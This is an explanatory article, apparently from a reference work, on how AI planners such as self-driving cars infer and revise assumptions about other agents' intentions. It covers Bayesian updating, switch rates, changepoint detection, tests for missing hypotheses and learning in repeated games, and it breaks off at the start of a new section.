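# How AI planners revise their assumptions about what other agents intend

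## What it means to plan on an assumption about someone's intention

AI systems that act among people or other AI systems have to plan around what those others will do next, which usually means assuming something about what they intend. For example, a self-driving car may be nearing a side road where another car is waiting. The self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses its speed and path, can't observe what the other driver intends. It should hold speed and pass if the driver is going to yield, but brake now if the driver is going to pull out. If it brakes for a driver who is yielding, both cars can end up stopped, each waiting for the other. If it holds speed when the driver is pulling out, the cars may crash, and some real crashes began that way. The planner has to act before it can be sure, so it relies on a working assumption about the driver's intention until evidence changes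 it.

Human drivers have the same problem. Britain's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, warns them that another vehicle's indicator may still be on from an earlier turn, and that they should never take flashing headlights as an invitation to proceed. The evidence is often even vaguer at junctions without traffic lights. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions creeping forward and hesitation as the implicit signals a self-driving car has to interpret. A driver who creeps forward may be pulling out or only trying to see past a hedge.

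### Intentions, policies, types and beliefs

An intention is the goal or course of action that another agent is pursuing. It differs from a wish. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people often intend to exercise without wanting to. The primer follows the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in defining intention as "choice with commitment".

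An intention is worth inferring because it involves commitment. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organize what people do over time and with each other. A driver who decided to yield a second ago is therefore probably still yielding. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives a formal account of agency that states when an agent can drop a goal. A planner can rely on another agent's intention for a while, but it has to detect when the agent no longer holds it.

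A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A type is a complete hypothesis about how another agent behaves, chosen from a list the planner considers. The planner at the junction might list two types, "yield" and "go", each with its own policy. Two drivers with the same intention can still be different types, for instance if one brakes early and the other late, but a two-item list leaves out such differences. A belief is the set of probabilities the planner assigns to the types or intentions on its list, such as 0.5 for each.

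An opponent model represents another player and predicts its actions. The name comes from chess and similar games, and researchers kept it for settings where nobody is competing. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls every other agent an opponent, including cooperative ones.

### Where the ideas come from

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the subject back to early game theory. In "fictitious play", which George Brown described in 1951, each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and treats those frequencies as the other's strategy. In 1967 John Harsanyi analyzed games in which players hold beliefs about one another's types. Chess programs mostly used no such models, because they planned against a worst-case opponent. Researchers later noticed that real players have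 weaknesses, and that a program that modelled those players could do better than one that assumed perfect play.

Plan recognition, the task of working out someone's goal and plan from their actions, developed separately in the late 1970s and 1980s, partly in dialogue systems that had to understand what a user wanted. Most of its methods assume that the observed agent doesn't know about the observer, which Albrecht and Stone call the "keyhole" setting. That assumption fits a junction badly, because the waiting driver is watching the approaching car too.

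Another approach came from cognitive science, where "theory of mind" means the capacity to attribute beliefs and goals to others. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modeled this capacity as inverse planning, which assumes that a person chooses actions sensibly given a goal and works backwards from the actions to the goal.

### Predicting an action and inferring the intention behind it

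These traditions differ in what they predict. A model can forecast that the waiting car will roll forward another half meter without representing why. A planner may also infer with confidence that the driver wants to turn right, yet be unable to predict whether the turn will come now or after the next gap. Albrecht and Stone draw a similar distinction. Methods that reconstruct a policy or compare types predict actions but not the goal behind them, while plan recognition identifies the goal but often leaves the next action uncertain.

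Even if a planner forecasts another agent's actions well, the agent's intention can matter when the situation changes. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a method that represents another agent as a short program and predicts only its actions. The paper suggests that, if a belief is just a disposition to act, predicting an agent's internal decision states amounts to inferring its beliefs. This seems right as long as the situation stays familiar. But a driver who always lets trucks go first may be courteous or may be afraid of trucks. Both explanations fit the driver's behavior at past junctions, but they lead to different predictions when a small car arrives.

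Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and an observer knows exactly what the AI is trying to maximize and has complete data on the effects of each treatment. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the AI fit every earlier observation, but they predict different choices. Under one, the second treatment has an expected score of 0.8 and the first has 0.2. Under the other, the first has 0.8 and the second has 0.4. The observer therefore can't tell from the earlier data which treatment the AI will choose. The result assumes an agent that optimizes well against a causal model of its world, so it applies only loosely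 to human drivers.

Experiments with current AI models find related gaps. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studied pairs of agents working together in a simulated environment, and first gave them credit for naming either their partner's current action or its next one. When the same runs were rescored to count only the next action, accuracy fell by about a third, so much of the apparent anticipation was recognition of an action already under way. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) distinguishes language models' ability to learn to predict an opponent from their ability to report a belief about that opponent, and success at one is weak evidence of the other.

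### One turn of the loop

A planner revises its assumption about another agent's intention in a cycle, however it represents that agent. Suppose the waiting car is creeping toward the main road, and the planner initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to "yield" and 0.5 to "go".

1. Predict. The planner works out what each type would probably do next. A yielding driver slows the creep with probability 0.8, a driver who is going with probability 0.2.
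2. Observe. The other car slows.
3. Compare. "Yield" gave this observation four times the probability that "go" did.
4. Revise the belief. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability that the type gave to the observation, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

$$P(\text{yield}\mid\text{slows})=\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8$$

5. Replan. The planner chooses speed and path again, now with 0.8 on "yield", and the cycle restarts from there.

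If the car had kept creeping at the same pace, the belief in "yield" would have fallen to 0.2. The result also depends on the starting belief. A planner that began with 0.95 on "yield" and then saw the car fail to slow would still put about 0.83 on it, which is more than the undecided planner does after seeing the car slow. Whether repeated updating corrects a bad starting belief depends on conditions that a single update doesn't show.

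The 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. In inverse planning they come from a model of how the other agent plans. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a common form, which, leaving aside the agent's own beliefs about the world, is

$$P(a\mid g)=\frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta Q_g(a')}}$$

Here $Q_g(a)$ is the estimated cost of reaching goal $g$ if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost option. With two options, odds of four to one mean that $\beta$ times the cost difference is about 1.39. Halving $\beta$, to describe a more erratic driver, reduces the odds to two to one, and seeing the same car slow down then raises the belief only to 0.67. So the strength of the evidence depends on a second assumption, about how sensibly the other driver acts.

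*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) presents a case study in which a car revises its assumption about another driver several times. The car approaches a four-way intersection without signals and initially treats the other driver as equally likely to be aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It makes small probing moves and observes the response. Its belief shifts toward "aggressive", then toward "neutral", and settles on "cooperative" once the other driver yields. The probing also helped cause the other driver to yield, so the car partly influenced the intention it was trying to infer.

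### Three faults with different remedies

Suppose the planner has reached a probability of 0.8 for "yield" and the other car pulls out anyway. The assumption may have been wrong from the start, because the driver always meant to go and slowed only to change gear. Or the driver may have meant to yield, then changed their mind on seeing a gap. A third possibility is a missing hypothesis, where the planner's list of possible intentions didn't include the true one. For example, the driver may have been rolling forward while looking at a phone, which neither "yield" nor "go" describes.

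New evidence that contradicts a belief can't in general show, by itself, whether the belief was always wrong or the world has changed. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird thought to have a broken wing. If the wing turns out to be fine, either it has healed or it was never broken. Logicians nonetheless treat the two cases separately. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, describe belief revision as deciding which old beliefs to discard, and belief update as deciding what changed in the world.

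If the assumption was wrong from the start, the planner needs more evidence of the same kind. The driver's intention hasn't changed, so every earlier observation is still relevant and the planner should keep them all. Ordinary Bayesian updating does this, provided that the driver's true type started with a probability above zero.

After a switch, the old observations describe an intention that no longer exists. A planner that still gives them full weight has a stale assumption, one that no longer fits the evidence but still guides the plan. Friedman and Halpern note that Bayesian updating, like belief revision, assumes that the statements it deals with don't change their truth over time. That holds for "the driver intended to yield at noon" but not for "the driver intends to yield." The calculation above therefore also needs an account of how often intentions change and into what. *Trajectory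 Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) stresses that the change may come without any visible sign.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues rank methods for handling changing agents by sophistication. The least sophisticated is to ignore the change. A planner can also forget older observations, prepare responses to a set of expected strategies, learn models of the other agent, or reason about how that agent is reasoning. Forgetting takes little computation, but it discards useful evidence when the other agent's intention hasn't changed.

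A planner can't find a hypothesis missing from its list by gathering more evidence or forgetting faster, because Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list with each other. Suppose the waiting car reverses, which "yield" had given a probability of 0.004 and "go" a probability of 0.001. The ratio is again four to one, so the belief in "yield" again rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the planner had put the chance of seeing this at one in 400. Albrecht and Stone note more generally that such beliefs measure relative likelihood, and that all the probability can end up on a model that is badly wrong.

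The remedy is to ask separately whether any type predicts well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. A person pushes the arm down because they want the cup kept near the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences leaves out distance to the table. The method estimates $\beta$ along with the preference. If $\beta$ is low for every preference on the list, none of them explains the push, and the robot should give the push less weight. This is a form of model confidence, a running estimate of how well the planner's model predicts the other agent. The method can fail, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, because an unlisted preference can resemble a listed one plus a little noise, and this happens more often with a richer list.

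### Why revising too readily is also a fault

Actions are noisy evidence of intention, so dropping an assumption at the first contrary sign can be a mistake. A driver's foot may slip, or a sensor reading may be wrong, and a planner that treats each such event as a change of mind will brake and restart for no reason. A revision made when the other agent's intention hasn't changed is a false alarm.

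False alarms can also damage the interaction itself. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, study a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and chance sometimes flips the chosen action. If a player treats every flipped action as deliberate, it retaliates, the partner retaliates in turn, and cooperation breaks down. In the paper's simplest case, a player should treat a single defection as accidental only if its prior belief that the partner means to cooperate exceeds one minus the flip rate, which is 0.9 for a flip rate of 10 percent.

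Against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy of copying the other player's last move, an agent built to infer the intentions behind noisy actions did better than one that took actions at face value. Two intention-inferring agents playing each other also cooperated more when noise flipped 5 percent of their moves. But their cooperation collapsed at flip rates between 10 and 15 percent, as each agent's suspicion made the other more suspicious. The intention-inferring agent also scored slightly less against a partner open to exploitation, because it was more forgiving.

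How much one observation should change a belief depends on how noisy the signal is and how often change happens. Wang, Wu and Wu (2026) tested how people make this judgment in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*. Participants saw balls drawn from a mostly red urn that might be swapped, at any draw, for a mostly blue one. With a swap chance of 1 percent per draw and urns mixed 60 to 40, Bayes' rule gives only about a 1.5 percent probability of a swap if the first ball is blue. With a swap chance of 10 percent and urns mixed 90 to 10, the probability is 50 percent. Participants knew both numbers before each trial, but still tended to revise too much in the stable, noisy setting and too little in the changeable, clear one. A planner at a junction usually also has to estimate how often other agents change their intentions and how clearly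 their behaviour shows them.

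## The mathematics of updating a belief about another agent

A planner at a junction usually sees several movements of the waiting car before it has to commit itself, so it applies Bayes' rule many times over. After a history of observations $H_t$, its belief in a type $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta\mid H_t)=\frac{L(H_t\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}L(H_t\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the planner's initial belief, and $L(H_t\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well type $\theta$ accounts for everything seen so far. The denominator sums over all the types on the planner's list.

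*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) analyzes planners that work this way. It treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action. An expert can write these programs, or software can generate them from the rules of a game or learn them from past behavior. The formula does not specify how to calculate the likelihood, and the method chosen affects which kinds of behavior the planner can learn.

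### Combining many observations

The usual choice is to multiply the probabilities that the type gave to each observed action:

$$L(H_t\mid\theta)=\prod_{\tau}\pi(a_\tau\mid H_\tau,\theta)$$

At the junction, a car that intends to yield slows with probability 0.8, and one that intends to go slows with probability 0.2, so the odds on "yield" grow fourfold each time the car slows. From even odds, three slowings bring the probability of "yield" to about 0.98. A few observations can also offset a poor prior. A planner that starts with a probability of only 0.001 on "go" reaches roughly even odds after seeing the car fail to slow five times.

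Albrecht and colleagues prove that, with this "product posterior", the planner's predictions of future actions eventually come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities if the other agent keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every listed type starts with a probability above zero. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. *The speed of rational learning* (1999) gives a rate for results of this kind. Except in a share of periods that shrinks toward zero, the error in near-term predictions falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so cutting the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many observations.

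The theorem concerns predictions, and a planner can predict correctly without ever learning the type. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, a partner cooperates as long as the planner does. If the planner defects, the partner may start defecting forever, with a probability of 0.1 under one type and 0.5 under the other. A planner that always cooperates sees identical behavior from both types, so it predicts perfectly but never learns which one it faces. If it defects once and the partner retaliates immediately, the odds move to five to one in favor of the type with the 0.5 probability. They stay there because both types now defect forever. Not knowing the type matters only when the planner considers an action it hasn't tried, such as that first defection.

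The product posterior can become undefined if the agent's type changes. Suppose one type always plays A, the other always plays B, and a coin toss picks the type every round. Once both actions have appeared, each type has a likelihood of zero, because it never plays one of them, and the formula divides zero by zero.

Albrecht and colleagues therefore also study a "sum posterior", which adds the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the coin-toss example, it settles correctly on 0.5 for each type. But if the true type always plays A and the other type plays A or B at random, each round adds 1 to the true type's total and 0.5 to the other's, so the belief in the true type settles at two thirds instead of one. Their proof that the sum posterior learns the right proportions requires that, in the long run, the types hardly ever share an action or act at random. The junction example meets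 neither requirement, since "yield" and "go" both allow both movements. If the driver is yielding, "yield" gains 0.68 per observation on average and "go" gains 0.32, so the belief in "yield" settles at 0.68 instead of one.

When there are several other agents, their types may depend on each other. Suppose that in every round, one of two other players is chosen at random to take type A and the other takes type B. The sum posterior treats the players separately, so it ends up giving probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations of types, including the two that never occur. Scoring whole combinations corrects this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of players.

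### What the prior changes

Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior matters even when a few observations can outweigh a bad one. They compared ten ways of computing the prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. The planner's list always held ten types, including the other player's true type. The planner often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20, but the choice of prior could still change its long-run payoff in games of up to 10,000 rounds.

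The prior affects the planner's opening moves. The other player adapts to those moves, and the game can settle into a different pattern. Looking further ahead sometimes helped the planner recover from a bad opening. In other games it made the prior matter more, because differences between the types appeared only when the planner looked that far ahead. A prior that favored the types the planner could earn most against consistently raised its payoffs. Favoring a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the gain did not come merely from concentrating the belief on fewer types.

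At a junction, a planner that starts out expecting the other driver to yield could hold its speed, which may persuade that driver to wait. We can't tell from the experiments how much the prior matters when the other agent's true type is missing from the planner's candidates, because they always included it.

### How a belief gets stuck

Suppose the waiting car slows ten times in a row. The odds on "yield" are now $4^{10}$, about a million to one. If the driver then decides to go, each observation of the car not slowing divides the odds by four, so the planner needs ten of them to return to even odds.

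That is the best case, because a driver who intends to go still slows on one observation in five, which pushes the odds back up. The return therefore takes about 17 observations on average. At two observations a second, this is more than eight seconds, and the car may have pulled out long before then. The detection delay also grows with the amount of earlier evidence. If a driver had slowed a hundred times, the planner would need a hundred contrary observations to cancel the earlier ones, even though those are no longer relevant.

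The sum posterior is less extreme after ten slowings, at 0.8, but it also needs ten contrary observations to return to 0.5. It estimates how much of the time each type has been active, not which type is active now. An agent whose type changes at random every round has no intention in Bratman's sense, so the planner needs a model in which intentions last but can end.

No evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero, because updating multiplies the existing probability and zero times anything is still zero. A designer may introduce a zero by treating some behavior as impossible. Software can also produce one when a long run of one-sided evidence makes a probability so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

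### Allowing for a switch

The planner can avoid this by assuming, before each observation, that the other agent may have changed its mind since the last one. With a 2 percent chance of a switch per step in either direction, a belief $b$ in "yield" first becomes

$$b'=0.98\,b+0.02\,(1-b)$$

and the planner then applies Bayes' rule to $b'$ as before. However often the car slows, the belief now levels off near 0.99, where the allowance for a switch removes as much confidence as each new slowing adds. When the car stops slowing, the belief falls to 0.90, then 0.66, then 0.32. Three contrary observations have taken it below one half, where the earlier planner needed at least ten.

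The drawback is more false alarms. A driver who is still yielding fails to slow on any one observation with probability 0.2, so any three observations in a row will all be failures 0.8 percent of the time ($0.2^3$). If the planner keeps watching a yielding driver, the first run of three failures will come after about 155 observations on average, or a little over a minute at two observations a second. That rate may be acceptable for a short wait at a junction, but it would be a nuisance for a robot working beside the same person all day.

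Changing the assumed switch rate trades detection delay against false alarms:

| Assumed chance of a switch per step | Highest belief in "yield" | Contrary observations needed to fall below one half | Chance that a yielding driver produces such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9997 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 2% | 0.993 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.964 | 2 | 4% |

The detection delay changes slowly with the assumed rate at which drivers change their minds. Raising that rate a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, shortens the delay by three observations and makes a false alarm more than a hundred times as likely. A rough estimate of the rate may therefore be good enough for detecting switches, but false alarms are much more sensitive to it.

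The switch term also matters when the planner can't see the other car. If a van hides the waiting car for 20 steps, the belief in "yield" drifts from 0.993 down to about 0.72, since the driver has had 20 chances to reconsider. Without the term, the planner would still put the odds of "yield" at a million to one when the van moves away.

A forgetting factor is a simpler way to get a similar effect. Before each update, the planner raises the old odds to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks the influence of older evidence. At the junction, a factor of 0.72 gives almost the same behavior as the 2 percent switch rate, with the belief leveling off at 0.993 and falling below one half after three contrary observations. The two methods give different results while the van hides the car. If the planner applies the factor at every step, its belief falls almost exactly to 0.5, as though it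 had never seen the car. A switch rate also describes how drivers behave, so researchers can check it against recorded traffic. The value 0.72 suits only this strength of evidence, and a sharper sensor would need a different value.

### Tracking how long the current behavior has lasted

A planner may want to notice a change without listing in advance what the other agent could change to. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a method that estimates the "run length", the number of steps since the behavior last changed. At every step the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The chance of a drop is the hazard $h$. For each possible run length $r$, the method calculates

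$$P(r_t=r_{t-1}+1,\;x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1},\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t\;(1-h)$$

$$P(r_t=0,\;x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_{t-1},\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t\;h$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the data so far and $\pi_t$ is how probable the newest observation was, judging only by the data since the start of that run. To predict the next observation, the method averages over the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

While behavior stays the same, the long runs keep most of the weight because they draw on more data and so predict well. After a change they predict badly, and the weight moves to short runs that contain only recent observations. The method therefore discards old evidence mainly when new evidence conflicts with it, whereas a forgetting factor discards it continually.

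The 2 percent calculation is a small case of the same mathematics. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the recursion as essentially the one used for hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes over time. If the planner assumes that the driver chooses again between "yield" and "go" with equal probability at each changepoint, half of those choices will repeat the old intention, so a hazard of 4 percent gives a 2 percent chance of a switch.

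The hazard can also vary with the run length, which would suit a driver who grows impatient and becomes more likely to change from "yield" to "go" the longer the wait lasts. The assumption that what follows a changepoint is independent of what came before is less suitable. A driver who gives up on turning right may well turn left, but is unlikely to start reversing. A planner that lists its types can instead give each kind of switch its own probability.

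Every new observation adds another possible run length, so each update takes more computation than the last. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as one in 10,000. The average computation per update then stays roughly proportional to the expected run length.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on measurements from drilling a well, on daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and on the dates of coal-mining disasters. In the 4,050 drilling measurements, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the average reading jumped, and the predictions became less certain just afterward, as they should with little new data. They chose the expected time between changes in advance, setting it to 250 measurements for the well. The predictions did not affect any of these series, which makes them easier to predict than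 another agent. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) puts the recursion inside an agent that chooses among options whose rewards can change. Switch detectors for games address the same problem with opponents.

### Why the belief can't reveal a missing hypothesis

None of these methods can reveal that a hypothesis is missing, because the denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one even when every type fits badly.

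Suppose the driver is looking at a phone and slows at random on half of the observations. Each slowing multiplies the odds on "yield" by four and each failure to slow divides them by four, so the odds rise and fall by chance. After 100 observations, they are on average about eight steps from even, or 65,000 to one in favor of one type or the other. The planner would be almost certain of an intention that the driver never had. Allowing for switches in intention caps the confidence at 0.99, but the planner then infers that the driver keeps changing their mind.

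Any particular long history is improbable, even under the true type, so a small denominator alone doesn't show that the planner's assumed types are wrong. For example, if a yielding driver slows with probability 0.8 on each occasion, the "yield" type gives any exact sequence with eight slowdowns in ten occasions a probability of only 0.7 percent. The planner has to compare this number with the probabilities of the sequences it would normally see if the type were correct.

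A planner can succeed even if none of the types on its list matches the other agent. Albrecht and colleagues describe a planner that has to choose the same side as an agent that alternates between left and right, starting with left. One of the planner's types always goes right, and the other repeats left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict "right" in the second round, so the planner succeeds by then. If its only type instead alternates starting with right, the planner picks the wrong side in every round, and its belief can't change because the list has no other type.

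Albrecht and colleagues call a list "critical" if it can trap the planner in this way, so that it believes its actions will complete the task when only other actions would. They suggest adding an opponent model that learns from the observed actions. In the example, such a model would eventually learn the true pattern, gain probability as its predictions improved, and let the planner choose the right side. They also prove that, under a certain condition, a planner with wrong types is as likely to finish its task within any given time as one that knows the true types. Checking that condition requires knowing how the other agent behaves, so the condition is more useful to a designer beforehand than to a planner during an interaction.

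### Testing a hypothesis during the interaction

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives a method for testing a hypothesis without comparing it to an alternative. The hypothesis can be a single type or the planner's whole weighted mixture of types. The test checks whether the other agent's actions look like ones the hypothesis would have generated.

1. Imitate. At each step the planner records the real action. It also draws an imitation action at random, using the probabilities the hypothesis gave at that moment, and so builds up a real sequence and an imitation sequence.
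2. Score. A score function rates how well a sequence fits the hypothesis. One of them divides the probability of each action by the probability of the action the hypothesis considered most likely, then takes the average. Under "yield", slowing scores 1 and failing to slow scores 0.25. Another compares the overall frequency of each action with the frequency the hypothesis predicts.
3. Compare. The test statistic is the real sequence's score minus the imitation's, averaged over the history and over the score functions in use.
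4. Learn which differences are normal. The planner generates more imitation sequences, usually 50 in the experiments, and computes the same statistic for each. It fits a skew-normal distribution to the results, which is a bell curve that can lean to one side. The lean matters because early results are often lopsided.
5. Decide. The planner divides the height of the curve at the real sequence's statistic by the height at its peak. If the ratio is below 0.01, it rejects the hypothesis.

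Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat this ratio as an approximate p-value, but it differs from a standard one. For a normal distribution, a ratio below 0.01 corresponds to a difference of more than three standard deviations. A correct hypothesis would produce a difference that large about 0.2 percent of the time at any one check, so the rule is stricter than a standard test at the 1 percent level. However, the planner repeats the check during the interaction, which gives it more chances to reject a correct hypothesis.

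The first experiments used agents whose action probabilities were random at every step and didn't depend on other agents' actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. With most combinations of scores, the test was right at close to 100 percent of the steps, whether the agents had 2, 10 or 20 actions. The frequency score on its own was very bad at detecting wrong hypotheses, because any two of these random agents use each action equally often in the long run. Ten imitation sequences gave an average accuracy of 90 percent. Using fifty raised accuracy by up to 10 percent, and using a hundred added almost nothing more. A cycle took less than 10 milliseconds even when it included fitting the curve.

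These accuracies are averages over 10,000 steps, so taking 100 steps to notice a wrong hypothesis would lower a test's accuracy by only one percentage point. Drivers at a junction don't wait that long. For the driver with the phone, the score described in step 2 averages 0.625 under "yield", against 0.85 for a driver who really is yielding. A rough calculation suggests that the test would need about thirty observations to have a better than even chance of rejecting "yield", and by symmetry the same is true of "go". Noticing a switch between listed types took three observations, so in this example a missing hypothesis takes much longer to detect, even with a test designed for it.

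The results were weaker with agents that adapt to the other player. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used the same 78 games as the study of priors, with three kinds of automatically generated behavior, including decision trees and small neural networks. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but gave mixed results on wrong ones. A decision tree chooses its action based on the other player's past actions. If a hypothesis is wrong only about a branch that the planner's actions never lead to, no passive test can find the error. Letting the planner's side act at random exposed more branches and improved accuracy, especially for decision trees, but a car in traffic can't do this. Accuracy for the neural networks stayed fairly low, partly because two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities.

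The test statistic also averages over the whole history. If the hypothesis was right for a long time and then became wrong, the earlier successes dilute the recent failures, so the test would be slow to detect the change. A rejection also doesn't show what the other agent is doing. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that the planner then try a different set of types or fall back on a cautious default plan. Unlike this test, which gives only a yes or no, model confidence, which robots use when they predict how people will move, is a matter of degree.

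### Agents that model each other

So far, we have assumed that only the planner is learning. If the other agent is also learning about the planner, its behavior depends on what it currently believes, and possibly neither agent's list of candidate strategies includes the other's true strategy.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer studied players in an endlessly repeated game. Each player has beliefs about the other's strategy, meaning a complete plan for how to act after any history of play, and always chooses what is best given those beliefs. If each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", the players eventually predict each other accurately. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

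An equilibrium needn't be a good outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always gives a player a higher score in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two Bayesian players with a grain of truth may end up cooperating forever or defecting forever. A player can sometimes learn to predict without an exact grain of truth. For example, a player who spreads its belief smoothly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to the exact bias, yet still learns to predict the tosses. This is one reason to describe other agents with continuous quantities, such as how hard a driver tends to brake, as well as with a short list of types.

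Learning can itself take players outside each other's lists. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that in many repeated games, players who optimize will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. The theorem requires beliefs to be open-minded in the sense that, roughly, the set of strategies a player can learn to predict doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats both players alike and includes trivial variations of its own members.

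Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin. A player with these beliefs should watch the opening move and respond to it, but that strategy isn't one of the three.

Suppose the matching player opens with tails and the other player with heads. The matching player then switches permanently to heads, to match what it saw, while the other player stays with heads, to differ from the tails it saw. From the second round on, both show heads and the matching player wins every time. The losing player has now seen one tail followed by heads, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails" and leaves it certain that its opponent is tossing a fair coin. Both actions are equally good against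 a fair coin, so it has no reason to change and keeps losing. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test could catch this mistake if it included the frequency score. The score that compares each action with the most likely one would be useless, because a fair coin makes both actions equally likely.

Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to a richer set of strategies is usually a more complicated strategy that is also outside the set. A player can't learn to predict every possible strategy either, because for any prediction rule there is an opponent that does the opposite of whatever the rule assigns the higher probability. Nachbar notes that learning may still succeed, but the theorem shows that making players open-minded can't guarantee it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the impossibility result to a larger class of games.

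In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reach a stronger conclusion by adding uncertainty about payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Suppose player B has alternated tails and heads for ten rounds, ending on heads. Player A predicts tails and plans to show tails to match. But if B is also good at predicting, B expects this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomizes, and a perfectly rational player randomizes only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. If the players' tastes can take any value in a range, the probability of a tie is zero. Foster and Young show that in games like this at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rule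 the players use and however far ahead they look.

The argument assumes perfectly rational players, so even a tiny difference in value determines their choice. It also concerns the players' own predictions; an outside observer might find that each side of the coin appears with a stable frequency while the players keep mispredicting the next move.

Later work avoids these results by limiting the games or requiring players to learn less. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that convergence requires only that optimal play be learnable, and that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players gain by matching each other. A junction is partly a coordination game, since both drivers want exactly one of them to go first.

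*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the grain-of-truth problem in general. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the class. The construction uses a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets programs query the behavior of other programs that may be querying theirs. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely, but it can't calculate how close it is at any given moment. The result proves that consistent mutual beliefs of this breadth exist, but it doesn't provide a planner that could run in a car.

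*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies the theory to language models. It models them as agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent at random from their belief and respond to it, instead of calculating the best response to the whole belief. Kang proves that such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, but the proof assumes a grain of truth and excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors. In simulations of five repeated games with the model Qwen 3.5-27B, the results matched the theory. Agents that predicted only the next move could reach an equilibrium of a single round, but only agents that inferred the opponent's strategy and planned ahead could sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. The agents played against copies of themselves, which probably makes the grain-of-truth assumption easier to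 satisfy than it would be between systems from different developers.

Two self-driving cars running this section's junction planner could get into the kind of loop Foster and Young describe. Each car's list contains "yield" and "go", but each car's real policy is closer to "go if the other one seems to be yielding." If both slow down, each becomes more confident that the other is yielding and starts to move. Each then sees the other moving and brakes, which is again evidence of yielding. Nachbar's analysis suggests that the cars need some agreement in place before they meet. Priority rules can provide that agreement on the road, provided each planner expects the other to follow them.

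## Planning when the assumption may be wrong

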